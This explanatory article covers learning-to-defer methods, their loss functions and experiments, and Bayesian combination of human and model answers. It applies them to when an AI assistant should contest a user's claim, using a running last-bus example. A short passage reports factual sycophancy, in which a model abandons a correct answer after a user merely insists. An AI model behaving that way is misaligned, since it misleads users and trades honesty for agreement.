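# Learning to Defer as a Model for When AI Should Contest a Human

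## What is learning to defer?

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to decide, for each case, whether to answer itself or leave the decision to a person. Researchers developed it for jobs like reading medical scans and screening online posts, where a program handles some cases and people handle the rest. An AI assistant faces a similar choice in ordinary conversation. Suppose a user planning an evening out writes that the last bus home leaves at 22:40 and asks for a plan built around that time, but the assistant's best estimate, from timetables in its training data, is 22:10. The assistant can accept 22:40 or tell the user that the time looks wrong.

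Whether the assistant should object depends both on how sure it is of 22:10 and on how likely this user is to be right about this bus. A user who has just read the notice at the stop is a better source than an old timetable, but one who half-remembers last year's trip is probably a worse one. Learning to defer centres on this comparison, so it is a natural candidate for a theory of when an assistant should accept what a user says and when it should object. The fit is far from perfect, because the method was developed for a specialist whose past answers are on record and who has not yet looked at the case, and neither is true of the bus passenger.

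### The reject option

The older half of the idea is to let a program decline to answer. An ordinary classifier (a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "malignant" and "benign") always picks a category, even when the evidence is weak. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) is the classic treatment of classifiers that can abstain. Under Chow's rule, the program calculates a probability for each category and abstains if the highest probability is below a fixed threshold.

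The confidence threshold depends on the penalties for wrong answers and abstentions. Suppose a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and an abstention has a penalty of 0.2. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, its expected penalty is 0.3, so abstaining is better. At 90%, the expected penalty is 0.1, so the program should answer. The break-even point is 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same penalty to point out that the program only needs to determine whether its chance of being right is above or below 80%, since the difference between 88% and 96% never changes the decision.

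*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), divides a system that can decline to answer into a predictor, which produces answers, and a rejector, which decides whether to release them. It gives two reasons to withhold an answer. A case may be ambiguous, because the categories overlap there or because the model fits that region badly. Or it may be novel, too unlike anything in the training data for the model's answer to mean much. More data often doesn't help with ambiguous cases. If the inputs lack the facts that would separate two categories, adding more inputs that lack the same facts won't help. A program that answers only its easiest cases will be very accurate but nearly useless, so designers have to trade accuracy on the answered cases against the share of cases answered.

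Chow's rule also assumes that the program's confidence figures are true probabilities. This property is called calibration. Of all the answers a calibrated system gives at 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. Hendrickx and colleagues warn against using the rule when a program has only estimated its confidence from data, as is normal in practice. They add that a single threshold makes sense only if calibration is equally good everywhere. If an assistant were well calibrated on capital cities but overconfident on bus times, using one threshold for both would make it object far too often about bus times.

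Work on the reject option usually makes a second assumption, that the penalty for abstaining is constant, and this one matters more for later work. It means that the rule for when to abstain doesn't depend on the skill of the person who then receives the case.

### The person downstream

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) dropped the fixed penalty for rejecting a case. They call the reject option "nonadaptive" because the model takes no account of the person it works with. In their set-up, the model sees each case first and either makes a prediction, which stands, or outputs PASS, which hands the case to a human decision-maker. The errors that result from a PASS are the mistakes that person makes on cases of that kind. They therefore train the model to minimise the errors of the whole pipeline, including the person's, and they called this learning to defer.

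Their example is a model that detects melanoma and can pass a case to a doctor, who can run further tests. The model is very inaccurate on melanomas that lack pigment, so under the reject option it would pass on every lesion that might be one. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty, because its guess is the best one available. To use invented numbers, if the model gets 60 of every 100 such lesions right and the doctor gets 50, a program that abstains below 80% confidence hands over all 100 and loses ten correct diagnoses. The threshold can also make the model answer when it should defer. On an illness that the doctor knows well, the model might be right 90 times in 100 and the doctor 97. The model clears its threshold and answers, making seven more mistakes than the doctor would.

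The same reasoning applies to bias. If a doctor's errors fall mainly on one group of patients, a less biased model should pass the doctor fewer of that group's cases. Learning to defer also includes the reject option as a special case. Madras and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent when the person's loss is the same on every case, as it would be for someone who never erred.

It can make sense to defer to a person who makes more mistakes overall, mostly because the person may have side information, meaning relevant facts that the system lacks. The doctor, for example, can examine the patient. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) mentions privacy as one reason such facts may never reach the model, and points out that this makes the task difficult because the system has to work out when the person's extra knowledge will help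 without seeing it. In the bus example, the notice at the stop is side information, and the assistant has no access to it unless the user mentions it.

Mozannar and Sontag also set out the vocabulary that much of the later work shares. The classifier gives the system's own answer. The rejector assigns each case to the classifier or the expert, a larger role than it has under Chow's rule. The expert is whoever decides the cases that the classifier does not, regardless of skill, so a doctor who misses most unpigmented melanomas is still the expert. The system learns from records that each contain a case, the correct answer and the expert's decision. These records show how the expert's reliability varies, where reliability is the probability that a given person is right on a given kind of question. Turning that into a decision takes some mathematics, but the basic idea, as in the melanoma case,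 is that whichever of the two is more likely to be right should answer.

Learning to defer aims for complementarity, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) cites a standard strict definition, which requires the team's error to be lower than its better member's. Dividing up cases can achieve this only if each party is better on some of them. If the model beats the doctor on every type of lesion, an ideal rejector never passes a case to the doctor, and the team performs the same as the model alone.

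Online platforms now commonly use this approach to moderate content, according to Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*. A model catches the plainly prohibited posts and sends the ambiguous ones to human moderators, who can draw on cultural context. Research has moved on to language models. Montreuil (2026), in *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*, lists ongoing work on handing over individual tokens (word fragments a language model produces one at a time), on experts who change over time and on deferring only part of a task.

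### Deferring, contesting and overriding

In the melanoma pipeline, either the model's answer or the doctor's stands. An assistant in conversation can likewise defer to the user, which means letting their judgment stand and planning the evening around 22:40. It can override the user by replacing their judgment with its own, for instance by quietly planning for 22:10. But it can also contest the claim by saying that 22:40 looks wrong, explaining why, and leaving the decision to the user.

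Two developers ask their models for something close to the last of these. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, gives the example of a user who wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with. Claude can voice its concerns, but should then attempt the fix the user's way. OpenAI writes in a summary of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, that it wants its models to help users "make their own best decisions". An assistant can respect a user's decision and still dispute the fact behind it. If the user insists, it can plan for 22:40 and still decline to confirm that a bus leaves then.

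People worry most about AI deferring too readily. An assistant is sycophantic when it agrees with a user more than the evidence supports. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) uses "factual sycophancy" to describe a model endorsing a claim because the user seems to believe it, when the model would otherwise recognise the claim as false. In an example from *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for the capital of the UK and the model answers London. The user replies that this is completely false, and the model apologises and says Edinburgh.

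The reversal in that exchange is sycophantic because the user offered no reason for it. Giving way is often correct, and an assistant that never did so would avoid sycophancy but stay wrong whenever the user knew better. Warranted updating means changing an answer because new information justifies the change. Shapira and colleagues judge this by the support available at the time, whatever later proves to be true. If the user says that the notice at the stop gives 22:40, an assistant that accepts this has behaved well even if the notice turns out to be out of date. It behaves badly if it gives in when the user merely insists, even if the user happens to be right.

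### From the pipeline to the conversation

Applied to the bus example, the input would be the question of when the last bus leaves, the user would be the expert, and the assistant would be both the classifier and the rejector. The assistant defers when it accepts the user's answer and contests when it does not. On this mapping, the assistant should contest 22:40 when it is more likely than this user to be right on this kind of question. An unsure assistant should therefore sometimes object, just as the unsure melanoma model should sometimes answer, and a fairly confident assistant should sometimes accept the user's answer.

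Researchers would classify conversation with an AI separately from learning to defer. Nalisnick and colleagues distinguish delegation, in which either the person or the model makes each prediction, from combination, in which a rule merges the two predictions, and from assistance, in which a person sees the model's output and then decides. Learning to defer is their main example of delegation, and talking a problem through with a chatbot is one of their examples of assistance. Mozannar and Sontag likewise describe AI-assisted decision-making as the reverse of their own setting, because the person accepts or rejects the machine's answer. Using learning to defer as a model for when an AI should contest a human therefore applies a rule made for delegation to assistance, where several of the rule's assumptions fit less well.

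Learning to defer assumes that the system knows its expert. Training requires a record of the expert's decisions, but an assistant typically meets a stranger. Madras and colleagues suggested pooling decisions from many people, because people tend to err in similar ways and a model trained on some could work with others. Later researchers treated unfamiliar experts as a separate problem. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) credits a 2024 method, L2D-Pop, with adapting to unseen experts from small sets of examples. An assistant doesn't have even a small set when the first thing it learns about a user is the claim it has to assess.

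The pipeline also assumes that the expert has not yet answered when the rejector uses the case to choose who will decide. The bus passenger has already said 22:40, and merely choosing between two answers can waste the evidence in that claim. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs a task in which the machine has access to one feature of each case and the expert to another, while the correct category depends on both. Even a system that picks the right answer whenever either party has it will make mistakes, because sometimes neither does. Suppose the passenger knows that the evening is a public holiday and the assistant knows the holiday timetable. Both 22:40 and 22:10 may be wrong, and the two can find the true time only by combining what they know.

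The training records for learning to defer also depend on knowing the correct answers. A hospital can often establish afterwards what a lesion was, but people rarely note at the end of a conversation who was right. For many things that users assert, such as that an essay is finished or a job offer is worth taking, there is no agreed answer.

Finally, the rejector decides which cases reach the doctor, and the doctor has no say in the ones it keeps. An assistant that contests a claim can only object, and the outcome depends on what the user does next. An objection, right or wrong, has no effect if the user dismisses it. One kind of mistake can also be worse than the other. If the assistant wrongly talks the user out of 22:40, the user leaves dinner half an hour early, but if it wrongly accepts 22:40, the user is stranded.

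## How does a system choose between its own answer and an expert's?

Learning to defer judges a system by the final answers of the whole team. Mozannar and Sontag count one error whenever the final answer is wrong, whoever gave it. Write $x$ for the case as the system sees it, $y$ for the correct answer and $m$ for the expert's answer. The classifier $h$ proposes $h(x)$, and the rejector $r$ outputs 0 if the classifier should answer and 1 if the expert should. The system loss is

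$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x)=0\}+\mathbf{1}\{m\neq y\}\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x)=1\}\big]$$

Each $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over cases. The rejector picks either the classifier or the expert for each case, and the formula counts only the chosen party's mistakes. Designers can put other penalties in the same formula, such as a larger one for a missed cancer than for a false alarm.

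### The optimal rule

The best rejector follows from looking at one input at a time, since a choice on one case has no effect on the loss from another. If the classifier answers, it should name the most probable category, and its chance of error is one minus that category's probability. If the expert answers, the chance of error is one minus the expert's reliability on inputs like this one. The rejector should pick the smaller of the two, so it should defer exactly when

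$$\max_y P(Y=y\mid X=x)\;\le\;P(M=Y\mid X=x)$$

where the capital letters stand for the same quantities before anyone knows their values.

Suppose an assistant is 80% sure of its best answer, so answering carries a 20% risk of error. If the expert is right 70% of the time on such questions, deferring carries a 30% risk, and the assistant should answer. If the expert is right 90% of the time, deferring carries a 10% risk, and the assistant should defer. The assistant's confidence is the same in both cases, so no fixed confidence threshold gives the right decision with both experts. If it has the first expert for half of these questions and the second for the other half, it gets 80% right by always answering or always deferring, but 85% by choosing the option with the lower risk of error each time.

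In *When More Experts Hurt*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) explain that if consulting the expert has a cost of $c$, deferring is worthwhile only if the expert is more accurate than the classifier by at least $c$. At a cost of 0.15, an assistant that is more than 75% accurate should answer the question itself, even if the expert is right 90% of the time.

This rule averages the expert's reliability over everything the system cannot see, including whether the expert has side information about the current case. It also doesn't use the expert's opinion of the case, because the expert has not answered yet.

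### A loss that a computer can minimise

The system has to learn both probabilities from records. Training a neural network means repeatedly making small changes to its parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. The system loss counts errors, and a small change usually alters no answers, so the training algorithm can't tell which direction would lower the loss. Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute for the error count.

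Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats deferral as one more category. With $K$ categories, the network produces $K+1$ scores, the last of them for deferral, written $\perp$. A standard function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers $p_1,\dots,p_K,p_\perp$ that add up to 1. The loss on one record is

$$-\log p_y-\mathbf{1}\{m=y\}\log p_\perp$$

The $p_y$ term falls as the network puts more weight on the correct category. The $p_\perp$ term applies only to records the expert got right, and it falls as the network puts more weight on deferral. In use, the system defers when deferral scores at least as high as every category.

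To see why this works, average the loss over all records with the same $x$. The average is

$$-\sum_y P(Y=y\mid x)\log p_y-P(M=Y\mid x)\log p_\perp$$

An expression of this form is smallest when each $p$ is proportional to the weight in front of its logarithm. The category weights add up to 1 and the deferral weight is the expert's reliability, so at the minimum

$$p_y=\frac{P(Y=y\mid x)}{1+P(M=Y\mid x)},\qquad p_\perp=\frac{P(M=Y\mid x)}{1+P(M=Y\mid x)}$$

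When the assistant is 80% sure and the expert is right 70% of the time, the best answer gets 0.8/1.7, or about 0.47, and deferral gets 0.7/1.7, or about 0.41, so the system answers. When the expert is right 90% of the time, the figures are about 0.42 and 0.47, so the system defers. In each case the two figures have the same divisor, so comparing them gives the same decision as the optimal rule.

Mozannar and Sontag prove that their surrogate is consistent, meaning that minimising it over all possible functions also minimises the original loss. Any real network can represent only some of those functions, so the proof does not guarantee the same result for it.

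A system can choose who answers by ranking the options correctly, but to tell a user "you are probably right about this", it needs the probability that the user is right. Solving the formula above for the expert's reliability gives $p_\perp/(1-p_\perp)$. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, point out that this exceeds 1 whenever $p_\perp$ is above one half, and nothing in the training prevents that. In their simulation with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the estimate exceeded 1 for 39.4% of test images. Even after they rounded those values down to 1, the average calibration error was 7.58%. Their own loss, which trains a separate yes-or-no output for each category and for deferral, reduced this error to 3.01%. Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated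 and Consistent Learning to Defer*, traced the fault to the symmetry of the earlier surrogate losses and built an asymmetric softmax loss that produces valid probabilities.

### Why not compare two confidence scores?

The optimal rule suggests a simpler method, which is to train a classifier in the usual way and a second model to predict whether the expert will be right. The system defers when the second model's confidence in the expert is higher than the classifier's confidence in its own answer. This confidence-score method is consistent too, but Mozannar and Sontag constructed an example in which it does badly.

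One example has two groups of cases, and both the classifier and the rejector can only draw straight boundaries. The expert classifies the larger group perfectly. Part of that group needs a complicated curved boundary, and part is impossible to separate without the expert's side information, but a straight line can separate the classes in the smaller group. A classifier trained on all the cases minimizes total errors, and will probably end up with a line that doesn't separate the classes in either group.

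Suppose, for example, that 70 of 100 cases belong to the larger group. The compromise line is right 60% of the time in both groups, while the expert is always right in the larger group and right half the time in the smaller one. Comparing confidence scores sends the 70 cases to the expert and leaves 30 to the classifier, which gets 18 right, so the team scores 88. A classifier trained jointly with the rejector could ignore the 70 cases it would never answer and fit its line to the smaller group. If it then got 27 of the 30 right, the team would score 97. Both systems defer on the same cases, so the 9-point difference comes entirely from what the classifier learned.

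Mozannar and Sontag ran 200 random versions of a similar set-up, with ten features per case and 1,000 training cases. Joint training beat the confidence-score method by 6.39 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 3.71 to 9.06. Joint training also roughly matched an ideal system that knew which group each case came from.

Those figures come from a modified surrogate in which the classifier learns nothing from cases that the expert gets right. Verma and Nalisnick note that such reweighting makes the surrogate inconsistent. The original surrogate is proven consistent, but in this experiment joint training with it only matched the confidence-score method, because the network was still trained to fit every case.

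The advantage of joint training varied a lot across the other experiments. On CIFAR-10 with simulated experts, it averaged about one percentage point, but with only 2,000 training images the joint system scored 70.12% and the confidence-score method 62.33%. In a test on hate speech, the two were about equal. Joint training seems to help when the classifier is too simple, or the data too scarce, for it to learn every kind of case.

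That is less of a worry for an assistant built on a large language model, where joint training would also have a drawback. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Who Should Predict?* that joint training can leave the classifier with a high error rate on the cases it hands over. This is harmless in a pipeline, where nobody uses those answers. But an assistant that usually trusted a user about buses would still need a sound view of its own, or it would never notice when the user was wrong.

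### Three simulated experts

Madras and colleagues tested an earlier form of joint training against three kinds of expert. They had trouble obtaining real human decisions, so they simulated the experts using two real datasets. The tasks were to predict which criminal defendants in the COMPAS dataset would reoffend, and which patients in a health dataset had other illnesses that raise the risk of death. Each simulated expert was a small neural network that received a fact the model lacked, which was whether a defendant had reoffended violently or what main type of condition a patient had.

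The accurate expert had an error rate of 24% on COMPAS, where a baseline model had 29%. On the health data, the rates were 16% and 21%. A system with an ordinary reject option can also benefit from an expert who is more accurate than the model, so learning to defer had less room to improve accuracy. Most of its gain was in fairness, which Madras and colleagues measured by the gap in error rates between black and other defendants, or between patients over and under 70. For a given level of accuracy, learning to defer achieved a smaller gap than the reject option.

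The researchers created a biased expert by training a network to widen that gap. The deferring system adapted by deferring on fewer cases, often under a fifth of the total, and at different rates for the two groups. The reject option treated the biased expert and the ordinary one alike.

The case most relevant to an assistant is the inconsistent expert, who is reliable on some cases but not others. Madras and colleagues reversed 30% of the expert's answers about younger defendants in one experiment and male patients in another, which made the expert less accurate overall than the model. The best deferring systems still did better than either one alone. They deferred more often on older defendants and female patients, where the expert remained reliable, and less often on the rest. An assistant that only judged whether each user was better or worse than itself overall would lose this benefit.

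The simulation favoured the method in two ways. The extra fact on COMPAS revealed the answer for some defendants, since anyone who reoffended violently had reoffended. And the inconsistent expert's reliability depended on age or sex, which were among the model's inputs. If it had depended on something outside those inputs, such as how tired the expert was, the system could not have adapted to it.

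This approach did worse in later tests. When Mozannar and Sontag implemented it on CIFAR-10, the system learned never to defer, because the classifier's training loss kept falling towards zero while the expert's stayed constant. They also found that a fair expert doesn't guarantee a fair team. In the hate speech test, they measured how much more often each party wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for the expert, but 0.449 for the team that the confidence-score method produced.

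### How hard is it to find the best pair?

Finding a good classifier and rejector together can be extremely hard, even with very simple models. Mozannar and colleagues studied yes-or-no questions where the classifier and rejector both draw straight boundaries, and assumed that some such pair, together with the expert, makes no mistakes. When there is no expert, linear programming can efficiently find a perfect straight boundary if one exists. The researchers proved that once an expert is involved, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a pair even slightly better than coin-tossing unless NP = RP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

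The proof uses an expert who always answers "no". The team then answers "yes" only if the rejector keeps the case and the classifier answers "yes", which happens when the case lies on the correct side of two straight boundaries. An efficient way to train the team would therefore also efficiently learn regions defined by two straight boundaries, and earlier work had shown that learning such regions is hard.

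This is a result about the worst case, and it makes no assumptions about what the data look like. For problems of moderate size, Mozannar and colleagues give an exact method based on integer programming. For larger ones they propose a new surrogate:

$$-2\log\big(p_y+\mathbf{1}\{m=y\}\,p_\perp\big)$$

When the expert is right, the network can lower the new surrogate loss by favouring either the correct category or deferral, whichever is easier. The 2020 surrogate penalises the network for failing to learn the category even when it defers. In one simulation with 1,000 cases, the error rate was 7.5% for the best possible pair, 11.2% for the exact method, 17.8% for the new surrogate and 21.4% for the 2020 surrogate.

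The new surrogate also has a different guarantee, called realizable consistency: if the models under consideration include a perfect pair, minimising the surrogate over those models finds one. Ordinary consistency doesn't guarantee this for restricted models, so the 2020 surrogate can fail with straight boundaries despite being proven consistent. Mozannar and colleagues could not establish whether their surrogate was also consistent in the ordinary sense. Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved that it is in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024). The hardness result still stands because both guarantees concern the minimum of the loss, which training may not reach.

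### More than one expert

With several experts, the optimal rule compares the classifier's best answer with the most reliable expert for that input. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) extends the surrogate loss to this setting, with one deferral output per expert, and accounts for the cost of consulting each one.

Liu and colleagues found that adding experts can make a system less accurate, even though in principle the system could avoid any harm by ignoring them. They trained a system on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and gradually added simulated dog experts. Each expert was 85% accurate on five breeds and 75% accurate on other dogs, and guessed on everything else. As the pool grew, both the classifier and the whole system got worse.

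The cause is the divisor in the surrogate's solution, which becomes 1 plus the sum of the experts' reliabilities. With one expert who is right 70% of the time, the assistant's top answer, with an 80% chance of being correct, has a target of 0.47, and a runner-up with a 20% chance has a target of 0.12. With ten such experts, the divisor is 8 and the targets shrink to 0.10 and 0.025. The targets are still in the correct order, but a network learning from limited data can more easily confuse the two answers.

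Liu and colleagues' remedy is to reward only the correct expert with the highest score so far on each record. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, show that this lowers every other correct expert's score, so a rare specialist may never be chosen. Their own system stops categories and experts from competing by estimating the probability of each category in one part of the network and using a separate yes-or-no output to estimate whether each expert will be right. On CIFAR-10 with 32 overlapping simulated experts, it reached 91.9% accuracy, compared with 90.8% for the classifier alone and 71.2% for the 2020 surrogate. The differences were much smaller with answers from real people, where it scored 96.2% and the rival deferral methods scored between 94.6% and 96.0%.

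This brings the field close to the confidence-score method again. If the two parts of the new system share no parameters, its training splits into fitting a classifier and fitting a predictor of the expert's correctness, the approach Mozannar and Sontag warned against with their example. In tests on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, sharing a network gained only about 0.4 percentage points over keeping the parts separate. So with flexible enough models, a system can estimate its own chance of being right separately from the expert's and lose little. This suits an assistant, because its model already exists before any particular user starts using it.

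### Choosing what the expert gets to see

All of these methods treat the expert's knowledge as fixed. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets the system choose both who should decide and what extra information that expert should receive. The system makes both choices before seeing the information, and incurs a penalty for acquiring it. For each expert, the optimal policy finds the advice option, including no advice, with the lowest total of expected error and penalty. It then picks the expert with the lowest total.

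Suppose a system can send a question about a bus to either a passenger or a retired driver. The passenger is wrong 30% of the time alone but only 5% of the time with the current timetable, while the driver is wrong 20% of the time with or without it. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and sending the timetable as a loss of 0.05, the passenger's expected loss is 0.30 without the timetable and 0.10 with it, while the driver's is at least 0.20. The system should therefore send the passenger the timetable and let them decide, even though the driver is more reliable without it.

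An obvious way to train such a policy is to multiply a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the advice, but Montreuil and colleagues prove that this can be inconsistent. In their example, one expert has a penalty of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and another has a penalty of 0.20 either way. The right choice is the first expert without advice. Under one version of the product loss, each expert's score is twice the square root of the product of their two penalties, which gives 0.60 for the first expert and 0.40 for the second. The system picks the second expert because the first expert's score includes the 0.90 penalty for advice that the system would never have used.

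Training records may also include an expert's results with some kinds of advice but not others. Montreuil and colleagues deal with this by choosing one expert without advice as a reference, since every record shows whether that expert was right. They then estimate how often each option fails when the reference is right and when the reference is wrong. If an option fails 10% of the time when the reference is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, and the reference is wrong in 20% of cases, the option's overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 20%.

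The measured gains were small. On a fact-checking task where the advice was retrieved text, the average cost, including fees, was 0.576, compared with 0.584 for a method that treats each pairing of expert and advice as an additional category. On a fraud detection task, the average costs were 0.253 and 0.258.

For an assistant, the idea matters more than these margins, because contesting a claim is a lot like deferring with advice. An assistant that tells the passenger its timetable shows 22:10 gives them new information and leaves the decision to them. By the policy above, objecting is worthwhile when the expected drop in the passenger's errors outweighs the burden of the interruption. But an assistant would struggle to estimate that drop. The experts in these experiments were all computer models, so the researchers could run them on the same case with and without each piece of advice. That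 comparison isn't possible with a person, who will remember the first attempt.

### What records does the method need?

Each training record must include the input, the true answer and whether this expert was right. The surrogate losses use nothing else about the expert, so the record can leave out the expert's actual answer and side information.

The true answer has to come from a source other than the expert. In an X-ray example from Mozannar and colleagues, the true answer could be the consensus of three or more radiologists, and the expert a single radiologist outside that group. If the expert's answer also served as the truth, the expert would appear infallible and the system would learn to always defer. An assistant that learned from users' own judgments of who was right would have the same problem.

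Collecting both kinds of answer is expensive, so Mozannar and Sontag tested what happens when most records lack the expert's. They had 50,000 images with only the true category and 5,000 that also had human answers. They trained a model on the smaller set to predict which images the person would get wrong, and used its predictions to fill the gaps in the larger set. The resulting team of person and AI was right 96.29% of the time. The confidence-score method reached 95.09%, slightly below the person's 95.22% alone.

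For each image in that test, the "person's" answer was drawn at random from about fifty online workers' answers, so the system learned about an average worker rather than any individual. Other researchers have studied experts who are new to the system, and pools of experts that change over time, as in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026). But the basic method needs a record of the individual. For the bus passenger, that record would list earlier questions about buses, the passenger's answer to each, and when the buses actually left.

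## What changes when the person has already answered?

The optimal rule from Mozannar and Sontag decides whether the model or the expert should answer before the expert has answered. When a user writes "the last bus leaves at 22:40", the assistant already has the user's answer, so it no longer needs to choose between the user and itself. It has to work out which answer the user's opinion and its own support together.

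The answer itself matters because a user can be more believable when naming one time than another. If the assistant already considered 22:40 the second most likely time, it should accept that answer more readily than 03:15. The answer can also reflect information the assistant lacks, such as what the notice at the stop says. Nalisnick and colleagues show that lacking such information limits even the best rejector, while a system that combines the person's judgment with the model's can benefit from it through the person's answer.

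### The combination formula

Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, give a formula for combining a model's probabilities with a person's bare answer. For each possible answer, take the model's probability and multiply it by the chance that this person would say what they said if that answer were true. Then divide each result by the total, so that they add up to 1:

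$$P(Y=j\mid M=i,\,x)=\frac{\varphi_{ij}\,q_j(x)}{\sum_k \varphi_{ik}\,q_k(x)}$$

Here $q_j(x)$ is the model's calibrated probability for answer $j$, and $\varphi_{ij}$ is how often the person says $i$ when the truth is $j$. The $\varphi$ values make up the person's confusion matrix. For the bus passenger, one entry would be how often they say 22:40 when the last bus leaves at 22:10.

The formula applies Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence, with the person's answer as the evidence. *BASIL* (2025), a method for measuring sycophancy, also treats a user's stated belief as evidence and checks how far a model's update departs from Bayes' rule. *PLACO* (2026) uses an extended version of the formula for teams with several people.

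### A worked example

Suppose there are four plausible times for the last bus. The assistant gives 22:10 (A) a probability of 0.80, 22:40 (B) a probability of 0.15, and the other two times a combined 0.05. The user says B. Users like this one name the correct time with probability 0.70 and each of the three wrong times with probability 0.10. How an assistant could estimate the 0.70 is a separate problem.

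| If the true time is | Assistant's probability | Chance that the user says B | Product | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (22:10) | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.080 | 0.42 |
| B (22:40) | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.105 | 0.55 |
| Either of the others | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.03 |

The user's answer is now the more likely one, so the assistant shouldn't say that 22:40 is probably wrong. But a 42% chance of missing the last bus is still worth mentioning.

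The rule for choosing a judge in advance gives the opposite result. Before the user speaks, the assistant expects to be right 80% of the time and the user 70%, so it should answer A itself. That is the best choice if the assistant must answer before hearing the user, but it can do better afterwards. In 1,000 cases like this, the user would say B in 190, and the true time would be B in 105 of those and A in 80. Switching to B in those 190 cases and keeping A otherwise raises the assistant's accuracy from 80% to 82.5%.

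To find the reliability at which the two answers tie, write $r$ for the chance that the user is right and set the products for A and B equal:

$$0.15\,r=0.80\cdot\frac{1-r}{3}\quad\Rightarrow\quad r=0.64$$

So the assistant should favour B whenever the user is more than 64% reliable, even though choosing a judge in advance would require 80%. Much of the difference comes from the number of possible answers. A user who is wrong could have named any of three times, and would name B in only a third of those cases. On a yes-or-no question, a user who is wrong can only give the one other answer. If the assistant gives the two answers 80% and 20%, the tie comes at exactly 80% user reliability, and both rules pick the same answer.

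The break-even point also depends on which answer the user gives. If the user had named a time to which the assistant assigned a probability of only 0.025, they would need to be about 91% reliable before the assistant should favour that time over A. A single reliability threshold would therefore be wrong for many of users' claims.

### When many people make the same mistake

The example assumed that the user's mistakes are spread evenly, but often they aren't. Suppose the 22:40 bus runs only on Fridays and Saturdays, and 25% of users like this one wrongly give that time for a weekday. Since 70% are still right, only 5% name one of the other two times when A is true.

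The product for A is now 0.80 × 0.25, or 0.200, while the products for B and the remaining times are still 0.105 and 0.005. A now has a probability of about 0.65 and B about 0.34, so the assistant should contest the claim, even though neither its own confidence nor the user's overall reliability has changed.

Before hearing from the user, the assistant considers A 5.3 times as likely as B (0.80/0.15). When mistakes are evenly spread, a user is seven times as likely to say B when B is true as when A is true (0.70/0.10), so hearing B makes B the more likely answer. With the misconception, that ratio falls to 2.8 (0.70/0.25), and A remains more likely. The same holds whenever more than about 13% of users say B when A is true.

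A misconception weakens only the claims that match it. Users who wrongly say 22:40 are not giving a different wrong time, so a user who gives either of the other two times deserves more credence than before. An assistant that has only an overall score for each user would miss both effects.

Teachers see this clustering of errors in multiple-choice tests. In *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors*, Diener, Frick and Kriek (2026) measured how evenly students' wrong answers were spread using entropy, which is highest when all the wrong options are equally popular. They compared the results for hard questions on a standard mechanics test with misconceptions that other researchers had documented through interviews. On the questions with the most concentrated errors, most of the wrong answers were the option that matched a known misconception. On other questions,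 the errors were closer to random guessing. So the assumption that errors are spread evenly may be reasonable for one question and badly wrong for another in the same subject.

To apply the correction, an assistant must be able to identify common mistakes, and training on data that contain many human errors may not be enough to teach it this. *FoundationalASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight language models using records of 5,000 school students' answers to mathematics problems. The models identified the wrong option students chose most often with 47.9% accuracy, compared with 35.8% for random guessing, but did 15 percentage points worse than chance at identifying the one students chose least often. Stronger models may do better, but a model that can solve a problem can't necessarily predict how people get it wrong.

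### How well does combining work?

Kerrigan and colleagues tested the formula on two sets of photographs that online workers had labelled. One was CIFAR-10, and the other, ImageNet-16H, consisted of artificially distorted photographs in 16 categories. For each image, they drew one worker's label at random and combined it with a model's probabilities. These are the error rates, with the distorted photographs at the mildest of four levels:

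| Images | Person alone | Model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.62% | 6.10% | 2.85% |
| ImageNet-16H | 9.99% | 11.1% | 6.62% |

On both sets, adding the less accurate model removed about a third of the person's errors. Combining the two also helped when the person was less accurate than the model. At the strongest distortion, the workers were wrong 39.76% of the time and the model 22.07%, while the combination was wrong 19.63% of the time. The combined result can also differ from the person's answer. In one distorted photograph, a worker labelled a bear as a dog, while the model gave "bear" a calibrated probability of 0.78. After combination, "bear" was still the most likely label, at 0.74.

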